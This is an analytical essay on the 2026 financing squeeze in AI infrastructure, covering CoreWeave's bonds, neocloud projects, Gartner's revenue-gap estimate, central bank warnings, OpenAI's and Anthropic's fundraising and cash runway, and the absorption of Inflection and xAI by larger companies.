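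Oracle responded by looking for someone else to borrow the money for its chips, though this wouldn't lower their price. It was negotiating with Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Apollo over a special-purpose vehicle that would buy the chips and lease them to Oracle, according to Dong.

### Why CoreWeave's bonds fell

CoreWeave's troubles became acute in mid-October. On October 14, after a second day of selling, its unsecured bonds yielded more than 15% and its shares fell about 15.5% in a day, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). Phillips and Peck couldn't identify a clear trigger, though a bad inflation report that morning had briefly sent the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%.

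The weakness begins with CoreWeave's leases. The company rents data centers for 15 years or more, fills them with chips, and rents out the computing capacity for shorter periods to customers such as Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. When a contract ends, CoreWeave has to find another customer at the market price at the time, while its own rent stays the same. Some investors compare it with WeWork, which rented offices on long leases and let them out on short ones, but CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

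Suppose, hypothetically, that CoreWeave leases a site for 15 years at 100 a year, and a customer pays it 130 a year for the first five. CoreWeave makes a profit of 150 over those five years. If the price then falls by about a third, to 85, CoreWeave loses 15 a year for the remaining ten years, which wipes out that profit even before interest and the cost of replacing old chips.

The loans have a similar problem. Schmedders (2026) reports in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that one of them runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it. CoreWeave also depended on Microsoft for about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025.

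CoreWeave's lenders face different risks depending on which debt they hold. Nearly all of its existing debt still costs only about 7%, which Rike and Buchanan attribute to the top credit ratings of most customers with signed contracts. The unsecured bonds fund the next round of data centers, and their holders have no claim on particular assets. A yield above 15% therefore reflects investors' doubts about CoreWeave's ability to keep growing more than doubts about the data centers it already runs. According to Parekh, bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations.

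Nvidia, which sells CoreWeave its chips and owns some of its shares, has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. This promise is valuable if a customer leaves in the next few years, but less useful for a 15-year lease signed in 2026, which runs until 2041. CoreWeave would also be most likely to need the help when demand for compute was weak, and Nvidia's own sales would probably be weak then too.

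CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of company and act irrationally, and that CoreWeave's signed deals would more than cover its debts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that CoreWeave needed no financial backstop and said its cost of capital was falling. That could be true of its secured loans, but not of its unsecured bonds.

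The November results partly supported both sides. CoreWeave's revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion in the third quarter, and it had about $132.5 billion of signed business, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The signed business exceeded its $72 billion of liabilities, so Intrator's point about the deals is fair. But CoreWeave has to pay for power, staff and many more chips before it can collect that revenue. It planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, about three times its expected revenue. Interest expense equaled 23% of revenue in the quarter, and without it the company would have roughly broken even.

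CoreWeave also ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina 2026). That spares it from borrowing at 15%, but makes it more dependent on loans backed by a highly rated customer. Its growth will therefore depend even more on the contracts companies like Microsoft and Meta are willing to sign.

### SB Energy and Nscale

SB Energy is a developer mostly owned by SoftBank and also backed by OpenAI and Nvidia. It has contracts worth $430 billion in future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but needs $174 billion of capital to deliver on them and hasn't yet finished a single data center, according to Parekh. It had hoped to sell shares at a valuation of $50 billion, less than a third of the capital it needs, but put the sale on hold.

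Nscale, a British neocloud, had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, compared with nearly 500,000 planned. Anthropic has a $45 billion deal with Nscale but can exit if a large project in West Virginia is delayed. In October, Microsoft reportedly withdrew as the main customer for Nscale's first British data center, in Loughton, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. Nscale says that its relationship with Microsoft is unchanged and that it is looking at other sites and sources of power.

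Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts, so investors in its planned share sale had to rely on two customers, one of which could get out of its contract. The sale ran into trouble before the end of October, and so did share sales by two other AI infrastructure companies, Elice and Firmus.

A struggling supplier hurts the labs less than one might expect from these numbers, as long as the labs can switch to another. Anthropic's exit clause protects it if a project runs late. But a lab that leaves a late project still doesn't have the chips it was counting on, and the other suppliers may be unable to borrow too.

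### Projects that money couldn't have saved

At least 47 large American data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to a count by the data firm RegLayer, cited by Parekh. They can't all be attributed to the credit squeeze, because the count covers the whole year and many projects faced local opposition or had no power. More than 1,000 communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure, and utility regulators were refusing to connect projects that didn't bring their own electricity. The research firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of the planned American projects were credible anyway.

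A better way to sort the cases is to ask whether cheap loans would have removed the obstacle.

| Company and project | Main obstacle | Would easier credit have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale, Loughton | No grid power expected until the 2030s | No |
| Oracle, New Mexico | Late construction and doubts about power | No, but the banks could have sold their loans |
| SB Energy | $174 billion still to find | Partly, since it has yet to finish a data center |
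| Nebius, a neocloud | About 20% raised of the $250 billion it needs | Mostly |
| Firmus, an Australian operator | Shelved a share sale at a valuation above $30 billion | Probably |

Physical delays can also cause financing problems, because some contracts let customers leave if a project runs late. One hedge fund turned down a data center deal because the other party could leave if the project ran more than three months late, according to *AI债务融资激增*. A lawyer had seen contracts that gave customers the same right after 180 days. A project can therefore lose its customer because a power line is late, and without the customer's rent, lenders have little reason to stay. After Oracle's notice in September, investors read these clauses more carefully.

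This makes it hard to say how much of the slowdown came from finance. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, separates financial, physical and political limits on the boom and thinks all of them are healthy because they stop companies from building too much. He also expects hyperscalers to keep their access to money (Ma, 2026, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*). That seems right so far, since in one week of late October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Elon Musk said SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing.

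### Gartner's missing $4.9 trillion

Behind the worry about individual companies was a more general one, that AI might never earn enough to repay the buildout. On October 14, the day CoreWeave's shares fell, the research firm Gartner published an estimate of the shortfall. It calculated that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital expenditure and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It forecast that AI revenue would be at most $3.6 trillion:

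*$8.5 trillion needed − $3.6 trillion expected = $4.9 trillion missing*

The lower number is optimistic compared with today's revenue. If it covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $720 billion a year, almost 11 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. So Gartner expects AI revenue to fall far short despite growing very quickly.

The deadline probably makes the gap look worse than it is. A data center that opens in 2030 will have earned little by the end of that year, though its owner will already have paid for it. Its chips should earn for another three to five years, and the building for longer. The gap would also shrink if the companies built less, because they would need less revenue.

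Owners could lose heavily while their finished data centers kept running. Gartner also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Some might close, but those with finished data centers and good customers would attract buyers. That would change who pays for frontier AI and who owns the chips, with little loss of capacity.

Gartner's estimate is more useful as a warning to lenders than as a forecast of AI progress. Nobody can know AI revenue in 2030 to within a trillion dollars, and lenders who must be repaid by then have to decide whether to lend before they know what it will be.

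### Warnings from central banks

In November, the European Central Bank warned that AI debt was tying different parts of the financial system together. If confidence faltered, several kinds of investment could lose value at once and investors could pull back, making new projects harder to finance. Schmedders, a finance professor, stresses that this could happen without a big customer defaulting. When S&P lowered its outlook for Meta, it did the same for the separate companies that had borrowed to build two of Meta's data centers.

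The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt and commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets. Much of this consists of lease and contract payments that stretch years ahead, so it doesn't all fall due at once. The Bank also warned that joint ventures, special-purpose vehicles and circular deals make it hard to see who would bear the losses.

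Both warnings describe how a squeeze on weak companies could become a capital crunch for strong ones. Tucker Roberts of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm that had warned its clients about AI debt, says neoclouds increasingly need a technology giant to guarantee their debts, and there are only a few giants. Lenders may eventually refuse another safe-looking loan because they already own too many that depend on the same company. By late October, Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, had already sold about half of its large holdings of debt for a Meta data center and an Oracle data center.

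The markets showed only limited signs of this spreading. Lenders were nervous about AI but had not stopped lending generally. The cost of insuring Meta's and Nvidia's debt reached record highs in October. Early that month, the lowest-rated junk bonds yielded nearly 10 percentage points more than government bonds, up by more than two points in three months. For highly rated companies as a group, the gap was still 0.8 points, unchanged over the same period. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) had described a similar split in September, when buyers were cautious about AI bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms.

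Companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in value between June and mid-November. AI shares rallied at the end of November, but as Schmedders points out, higher share prices did not reduce the debts. In early December the weaker borrowers still had the same leases and interest to pay.

### New models in the middle of a squeeze

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, both among the most capable models yet. Labs spend the money one and a half to two years before a release, so they had probably committed most of the funding for these two models before the summer of 2025. Both would probably have come out even if lenders had refused every AI loan from September on, so their release doesn't show that AI development can do without easy credit.

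The releases are evidence against one version of the crash story, in which fear alone makes labs stop work. Nervousness among bond investors did not lead either company to hold back a finished model. This is weak evidence, though, because a lab short of money has every reason to release a model that customers will pay for.

The loans that neoclouds couldn't get this autumn would have paid for chips arriving in the second half of 2027. Nscale's progress toward 500,000 chips, SB Energy's first finished data center and CoreWeave's spending plans for 2027 will therefore be much better evidence of the squeeze's effect on AI progress than any model released in 2026. If those projects fall behind and the models of 2028 still arrive on time, the labs will have found the compute somewhere else, most likely from the hyperscalers. That wouldn't show that a longer squeeze would be harmless, because the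 hyperscalers were able to borrow throughout this one.

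## OpenAI and Anthropic raising money in the same weeks

The two leading independent labs asked investors for money while the neoclouds were struggling to borrow. OpenAI wanted $30 billion, cut that to $20 billion, and had about $11 billion by early November. Two weeks later, Anthropic raised more than ten times as much. Investors still had money for frontier AI, so the capital crunch can't fully explain OpenAI's trouble raising money.

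### Two sales to the same investors

In September, OpenAI set out to sell $30 billion of shares at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In late October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and then it cut the target to $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The largest backers were likely to come from the United Arab Emirates, in a deal that would also let OpenAI lease compute there. Investors had until October 30 to commit, but OpenAI extended the deadline after raising only about $11 billion by November 6, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* ("OpenAI is trapped in growth") (虎嗅网, 2026).

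Anthropic's listing raised more than the $81 billion in most headlines, which counts only the 980 million shares in the original offer, at $83 each. The banks running the sale took another 147 million shares, and seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately, according to Anthropic (2026). Some of the shares sold belonged to existing shareholders, so Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before fees. The seven companies provided more than a fifth of that, and some of their money will probably return to them as revenue because they sell compute or its parts.

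Anthropic had to accept a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range that press reports in October said it was seeking (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, based on prices in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026). At $83 a share, Anthropic sold almost 8% of itself. OpenAI was offering only about 1.6% and couldn't find enough buyers, which suggests that investors objected to OpenAI or its price more than to AI in general.

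The timing also hurt OpenAI. It wanted to finish raising money before Anthropic listed, because the two companies draw on similar investors, but Anthropic published its accounts four days before OpenAI's deadline. An investor in both companies called OpenAI the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*).

### What the accounts show

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
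|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Growth since a year earlier | almost 3-fold | 12-fold |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |
| Annualized revenue, end of September | about $50 billion | $71 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | about $50 billion (November) | $81 billion (October) |

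Growth was almost the same at both labs in the third quarter but diverged afterward. Anthropic added $10 billion of annualized revenue in October alone, while OpenAI's revenue stayed flat for two months and ended up nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the fourth quarter. 虎嗅网 attributes the shortfall partly to a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2.

OpenAI also had a credibility problem. In October it put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). A fairly innocent explanation, reported in Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), is that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If that accounts for the whole difference, the two labs had almost equal sales in September by Anthropic's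 method.

The choice of method makes little difference to the losses, because the partner's share is then subtracted as a cost. OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents. OpenAI often uses a smaller loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) ("OpenAI's quarterly revenue jumps almost 50% to $10 billion, but losses are still widening"). Anthropic would have made a profit excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic's smaller losses are the clearest reason to prefer its shares.

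Anthropic also has an advantage in its customers. More than 1,900 of them had each brought in over $1 million in the year to September. The retention figure in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) suggests that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. A business that pays by usage brings in more revenue as it uses AI more, while someone paying $20 a month for ChatGPT pays the same however much they use it, so heavier use only raises OpenAI's costs. OpenAI has 100 million paying users and now earns over half its revenue from businesses, so it is moving toward Anthropic's model, but from a weaker position.

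Anthropic's accounts also contained bad news. Its top five customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and nearly half of its revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Investors bought the shares anyway, perhaps because they could see these problems and factor them into the price. OpenAI's investors complained that its finances were opaque, and one adviser to wealthy people told the *Financial Times* that none of them wanted to take part in its funding round.

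### Why Anthropic reported a $104 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue. Almost all of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes, as in the first half.

Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion and can swap the loan for a fixed number of shares, which are worth $1 billion at the time. If the share price rises fivefold, the loan is worth $5 billion. Accountants treat the loan as a debt, so they record the extra $4 billion as a loss, though no cash has left the lab. When the investor swaps the loan for shares, the debt disappears. The other shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller part of the lab, but the research budget doesn't shrink.

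This charge was $94 billion at Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's operating loss over the same nine months was $1.26 billion.

Under the same rule, if Anthropic's value had fallen during those months, the notes would have been worth less and the company would have recorded a gain, just as raising money became harder. OpenAI's accounts have the same distortion. In one set of annual figures quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, its operating loss was $20.92 billion and its net loss was $60.4 billion. Net losses are therefore a poor way to judge which lab might run out of money.

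### How long OpenAI's money would last

A better measure is cash burn, which is how much more cash a company pays out than it takes in. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its runway, the time before the money is gone, is:

*months of runway = (cash on hand + new money) ÷ monthly burn*

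OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so to reach $45 billion for the year it would have to burn about $4.6 billion a month from April to December, compared with $3.3 billion a month at the 2027 rate.

| Cash available | Runway at the 2027 forecast | Runway at the April–December 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| $11 billion (raised by November 6) | 3.3 months | 2.4 months |
| $20 billion (the reduced target) | 6 months | 4.4 months |
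| $30 billion (the original target) | 9 months | 6.5 months |
| $60 billion | 18 months | 13 months |

OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish how much cash it holds, so the table shows how much time each sum would add. OpenAI probably has savings from earlier rounds, since Nvidia alone has invested $30 billion, and every $10 billion saved adds three months at the 2027 burn rate. The company hopes to list in the first half of 2027. A completed $20 billion round would roughly cover its burn for those six months, but with only $11 billion it would need another $9 billion from savings or elsewhere.

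The forecast for 2027 may be too optimistic. It assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion and that OpenAI will burn $40 billion, which implies spending of about $145 billion. If revenue came in 20% below forecast, as it did in the fourth quarter, and OpenAI cut nothing, it would burn $61 billion. At that rate, $20 billion would last less than four months.

Even if this round succeeds, OpenAI will have to keep raising money from investors for years. In a July presentation, it projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If that total still holds, OpenAI would burn an average of $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030.

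### Why the totals for OpenAI's compute disagree

Published totals for OpenAI's compute spending range from $600 billion to more than $1.4 trillion, but their yearly averages are much closer.

| Total | Period | Average per year | What the total represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $600 billion (February 2026) | To 2030 | About $120 billion | Target given to investors |
| About $856 billion (July 2026) | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion | Projection prepared for a computing deal |
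| About $1.4 trillion (November 2025) | Eight years | $175 billion | Sam Altman's total for OpenAI's commitments |

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the largest figure in a post on X. It works out to almost the same amount per year as the $856 billion, but covers three more years. Another total, $750 billion, is hard to interpret without an end date, because it would mean $150 billion a year over five years but only $94 billion a year over eight.

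The rise from $600 billion to $856 billion may partly reflect different definitions. Stan notes that the first figure covers compute, while the second also includes infrastructure. OpenAI's expected cash burn fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July even as this total rose, because partners finance much of the construction. This saves OpenAI cash now, but it will have to repay the partners through rent.

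OpenAI could avoid some of the spending in each of these totals. It can change its targets and projections, though its $300 billion contract with Oracle is a firmer commitment. OpenAI expects to pay out about $225 billion in 2026 and 2027 for everything, including staff, so at least $630 billion of the $856 billion must come in 2028 or later or be paid by partners.

Anthropic's commitments are better documented than OpenAI's and probably more rigid. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due by September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The rest runs to 2045. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*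 (2026).

Anthropic's bills for the next year look easy to meet. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The money from the listing brings that to about $264 billion, almost four times what it owes under these commitments by September 2027. The commitments then average about $116 billion a year through 2030, well above its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Anthropic can get through a short crunch comfortably, but it is relying heavily on continued growth to meet its later commitments.

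### Which bills could wait

Labs can most easily drop compute that they rent for short periods or can cancel quickly. Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Labs can often also leave projects that run late, as Anthropic can with Nscale's.

A lease on a finished data center is harder to get out of than a lease on an unbuilt one, because the owner has already paid for the chips and needs the rent to repay its lenders.

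That owner may still agree to wait if bankrupting its customer would be worse. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build for OpenAI and would struggle to find another tenant of that size. Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, according to the OpenAI accounts that Cape Fear Advisors quotes. It also owns part of OpenAI, so it has good reason to accept later payments, or shares instead of cash.

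Some of the cost has already moved to Nvidia. It has guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio data center that OpenAI is renting, according to 虎嗅网. That guarantee looked weaker by December, because S&P had put Nvidia's credit rating under review for a downgrade and Nvidia had disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls.

### What OpenAI could do if money stayed short

OpenAI has started by looking for more revenue. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that until the company goes public, its main measure of success will be "time-discounted revenue" instead of user numbers. This means staff should favor work that brings in money soon.

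Raising prices would be difficult. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October at a fifth of what OpenAI charged developers for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had won back customers partly through "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Subscribers may be less sensitive to price than developers, but charging 100 million paying users an extra $5 a month would bring in $6 billion a year if nobody left, which is only 15% of the burn expected in 2027.

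Cutting free services would save compute but lose advertising revenue, because free users now see ads. OpenAI's ad revenue reached an annualized $3 billion in early December, but that figure is extrapolated from Cyber Monday, one of the biggest shopping days of the year, so the true level is probably lower. Tighter limits for the heaviest free users make more sense than closing the free service, because most people would still see the ads.

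Cuts to research would save more. OpenAI's own use of AI agents is an obvious candidate. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at public prices, 62% more than in September, though the agents cost OpenAI less than that to run. But a lab that cuts training to save money may lose the customers it needs to pay for the next model. OpenAI's recent and disappointing GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, in the week to December 3, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release.

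Listing its shares looks like OpenAI's best choice, even at a much lower price. To raise $40 billion, enough for all of 2027 on the current forecast, it would have to sell about 3% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about 6% at half that. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to list below $1.25 trillion. A lower valuation would embarrass OpenAI and hurt staff and recent investors, but it would hardly slow research. The main danger is that the market becomes so bad that OpenAI can't list at all.

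OpenAI could then sell itself to a larger company, though few could afford anything near the current valuation. Or it could restructure by asking suppliers and lenders to accept later or smaller payments, or shares, either by agreement or through a bankruptcy court. It would have the most bargaining power if it asked while it still had several months of cash, because it could keep paying the suppliers that agreed.

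I expect OpenAI would cut training late, after trying to delay payments and sell shares at a lower price. Suppliers and shareholders would bear much of the cost before research slowed significantly.

### Financial pressure and safety work

There is little direct evidence so far that money trouble has changed either lab's safety work, and one example suggests otherwise. In September, the month it sought $30 billion, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest model to do safety research. On November 30, it wrote that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is OpenAI's account of its own sacrifice, but a company that cared only about its funding round probably would not have paused work on its strongest model.

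Brockman's memo is more worrying, because safety research rarely brings in revenue quickly. Reports of the memo mention no cuts to safety staff or compute, so for now it shows only what managers will reward.

Anthropic faced a different pressure, since it had plenty of money but wanted investors to buy its shares. Mowshowitz complains that its listing documents mention existential risk only briefly and play down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also points out that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own research. His criticism of how Anthropic presents itself is fair, but the documents are weaker evidence about its research because, as he acknowledges, lawyers write them to a standard pattern.

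In the November 2 amendment to its registration statement, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules, and new shareholders would have little power to make the company ignore them. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the founders and staff own shares, so they also have reasons to care about the price.

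Enforcing rules on customers already has a measurable cost. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic can afford to lose that revenue, but a lab with six months of cash left would be much more tempted to leave its rules unenforced.

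## AI labs absorbed by larger companies: Inflection and xAI

Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and SpaceX bought xAI in 2026. Most of the people kept working and most of the chips stayed in use under a richer owner. However, Inflection's frontier work seems to have paused, and SpaceX now has large debts for AI chips. OpenAI would be much harder to absorb than either company because its bills are much larger.

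### Plenty of chips, few customers

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 to build a "personal AI" for everyone. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others, which brought its total funding to $1.525 billion, according to Inflection AI (2023). It was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips with CoreWeave and Nvidia, and called it the largest AI cluster in the world. The round valued the company at about $4 billion, and some of the investment came as cloud computing credit, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*.

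Inflection's chatbot, Pi, did about as well as many competitors on common tests, but few people used it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later investigated the Microsoft deal. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) ranks Pi tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, well behind the ninth. Pi was free, and Microsoft told the CMA that with so few users, subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development. Inflection had begun a service for businesses, but the potential customers who spoke to the CMA saw no advantage in it over established rivals.

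The CMA removed many of Inflection's explanations from the published decision, so it is unclear how much cash the company had left. Inflection's basic problem was that it had to keep paying for new models to stay competitive but had almost no customers to help pay for them.

In March 2024, Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, a little more than one day of Microsoft's 2023 revenue. About $620 million was for a license to Inflection's models, and $30 million was for Inflection's promise not to sue over Microsoft's hiring of most of its 70 employees, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Microsoft also increased Inflection's credit line and took over computing clusters. Microsoft didn't want to buy Inflection itself because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot.

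Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Inflection used the license fee to pay Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times what they had put in. At that rate, the $620 million fee would cover about $413 million of investment, or just over a quarter of what Inflection had raised. The other investors must have received less, waited longer or been paid from other money.

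### Thirty-one months to a new base model

Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft told the CMA that the former Inflection staff worked only on projects centered on Copilot. The CMA concluded that they were continuing Inflection's plans for consumer AI inside Microsoft. Microsoft had a reason to understate this continuity, because the deal counted as a merger only if part of Inflection's business had come under Microsoft's control. But even if the CMA was right, improving an assistant is different from building a frontier model, and Microsoft had OpenAI's frontier models to use.

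What remained of Inflection turned to serving businesses. It limited free use of Pi in August 2024 to conserve chips, and The Decoder wrote that the company seemed to have left the race to build leading models.

Microsoft has since joined that race. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that by August 2026, a team under Ali Farhadi was building frontier models to make the company self-sufficient in the long term. In October, Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Suleyman told staff that it beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and needed a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) ("Microsoft AI chief says in-house MAI-Base-2 outperforms OpenAI's equivalent on a quarter of the compute").

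Suleyman was praising Microsoft's own product, but he probably had good information, since Microsoft has access to technical details of OpenAI's models. However, the comparison covers only the first stage of training, and by November OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Microsoft seems to be close behind the frontier. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) suggests the company intends to keep building models.

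Frontier work stopped at Inflection and seems to have paused for its team, but it had resumed at Microsoft by 2026. The pause may not have been complete, because Microsoft was already developing some of its own language models in 2024. Still, MAI-Base-2 came 31 months after the deal. By the earlier estimates, a lab with flat spending could have made about a year and a half of normal progress in that time. Microsoft could wait because OpenAI was supplying it with better models than Inflection's. A buyer that already has a good supply of frontier models has less reason to continue an absorbed lab's research.

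### What SpaceX took on

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models and also owned the social network X, was spending far more than Inflection ever had. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) gives results for 2025 as if SpaceX and xAI had already merged. Subtracting capital expenditure from EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and the declining value of equipment) shows roughly how much cash each division produced or used.

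| Division, 2025 | Revenue | EBITDA | Capital expenditure | Cash produced or used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.8 billion | −$3.2 billion |
| Starlink satellites | $11.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $4.2 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| AI (xAI and X) | $3.2 billion | −$1.2 billion | $12.7 billion | −$14.0 billion |

On the 2025 figures, SpaceX's rocket division used slightly more than Starlink's entire surplus. Almost all the money for AI had to come from savings, investors or lenders. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* therefore overstates Starlink's role when it describes Starlink as effectively subsidizing xAI.

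SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, paying entirely in shares. SpaceX's existing shareholders therefore gave up part of their stake in its rocket and satellite business in return for a stake in xAI, which was using more than $1 billion of cash a month. Musk ran both companies, so the deal is poor evidence that an unconnected buyer would have agreed to it.

SpaceX then increased its capital expenditure on AI, spending $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 60% of the total for all of 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in those three months. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted a little over five months.

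SpaceX listed its shares in June, after seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, and raised about $86 billion. Two weeks later, it sold $25 billion of bonds, according to Dong. Before the listing, ION Analytics had warned that SpaceX could spend the proceeds very quickly and might need to raise money repeatedly. The warning looks right so far, though SpaceX has mostly borrowed rather than sold more shares.

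The $40 billion of debt that Musk announced in October is for chips arriving in 2027. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*, most of it is callable, meaning SpaceX can repay it early. By November 20, the deal had apparently grown to about $44 billion. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) reported that investors wanted more of the notes than were on offer. An affiliate of Apollo buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX.

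CoreWeave had stopped selling unsecured bonds by then. As a separate company with $3.2 billion of revenue and a $14 billion budget shortfall, xAI would probably have struggled to borrow $44 billion in the same market. This is the best evidence that the merger protected xAI's spending.

### Starlink's income against the chip debt

Liz Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, places SpaceX between mature giants like Google and start-ups like OpenAI. It has a profitable business that is much too small to pay for its AI plans. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that Starlink's division earned $2.37 billion of operating income in the third quarter of 2026, while SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on long-lived assets.

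The $44 billion deal alone could use up everything Starlink earns. Suppose, for illustration, that SpaceX's rent has to repay the money over five years, roughly the life of the chips, at 7% interest:

*yearly rent = $44 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻⁵) ≈ $10.7 billion*

In the third quarter, Starlink's division earned at an annual rate of about $9.5 billion. It must also build satellites, and analysts expect its own capital expenditure to rise from $4.2 billion in 2025 to $22.8 billion in 2028.

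The AI division will therefore have to pay for most of its own chips. Its revenue nearly tripled in one quarter to $7.56 billion, more than Starlink's, and helped SpaceX make an operating profit. But this revenue includes rent from Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* treats Anthropic's lease as proof that the data centers are valuable whatever happens to Grok. That is good for lenders, but SpaceX isn't training Grok on the chips it rents to Anthropic.

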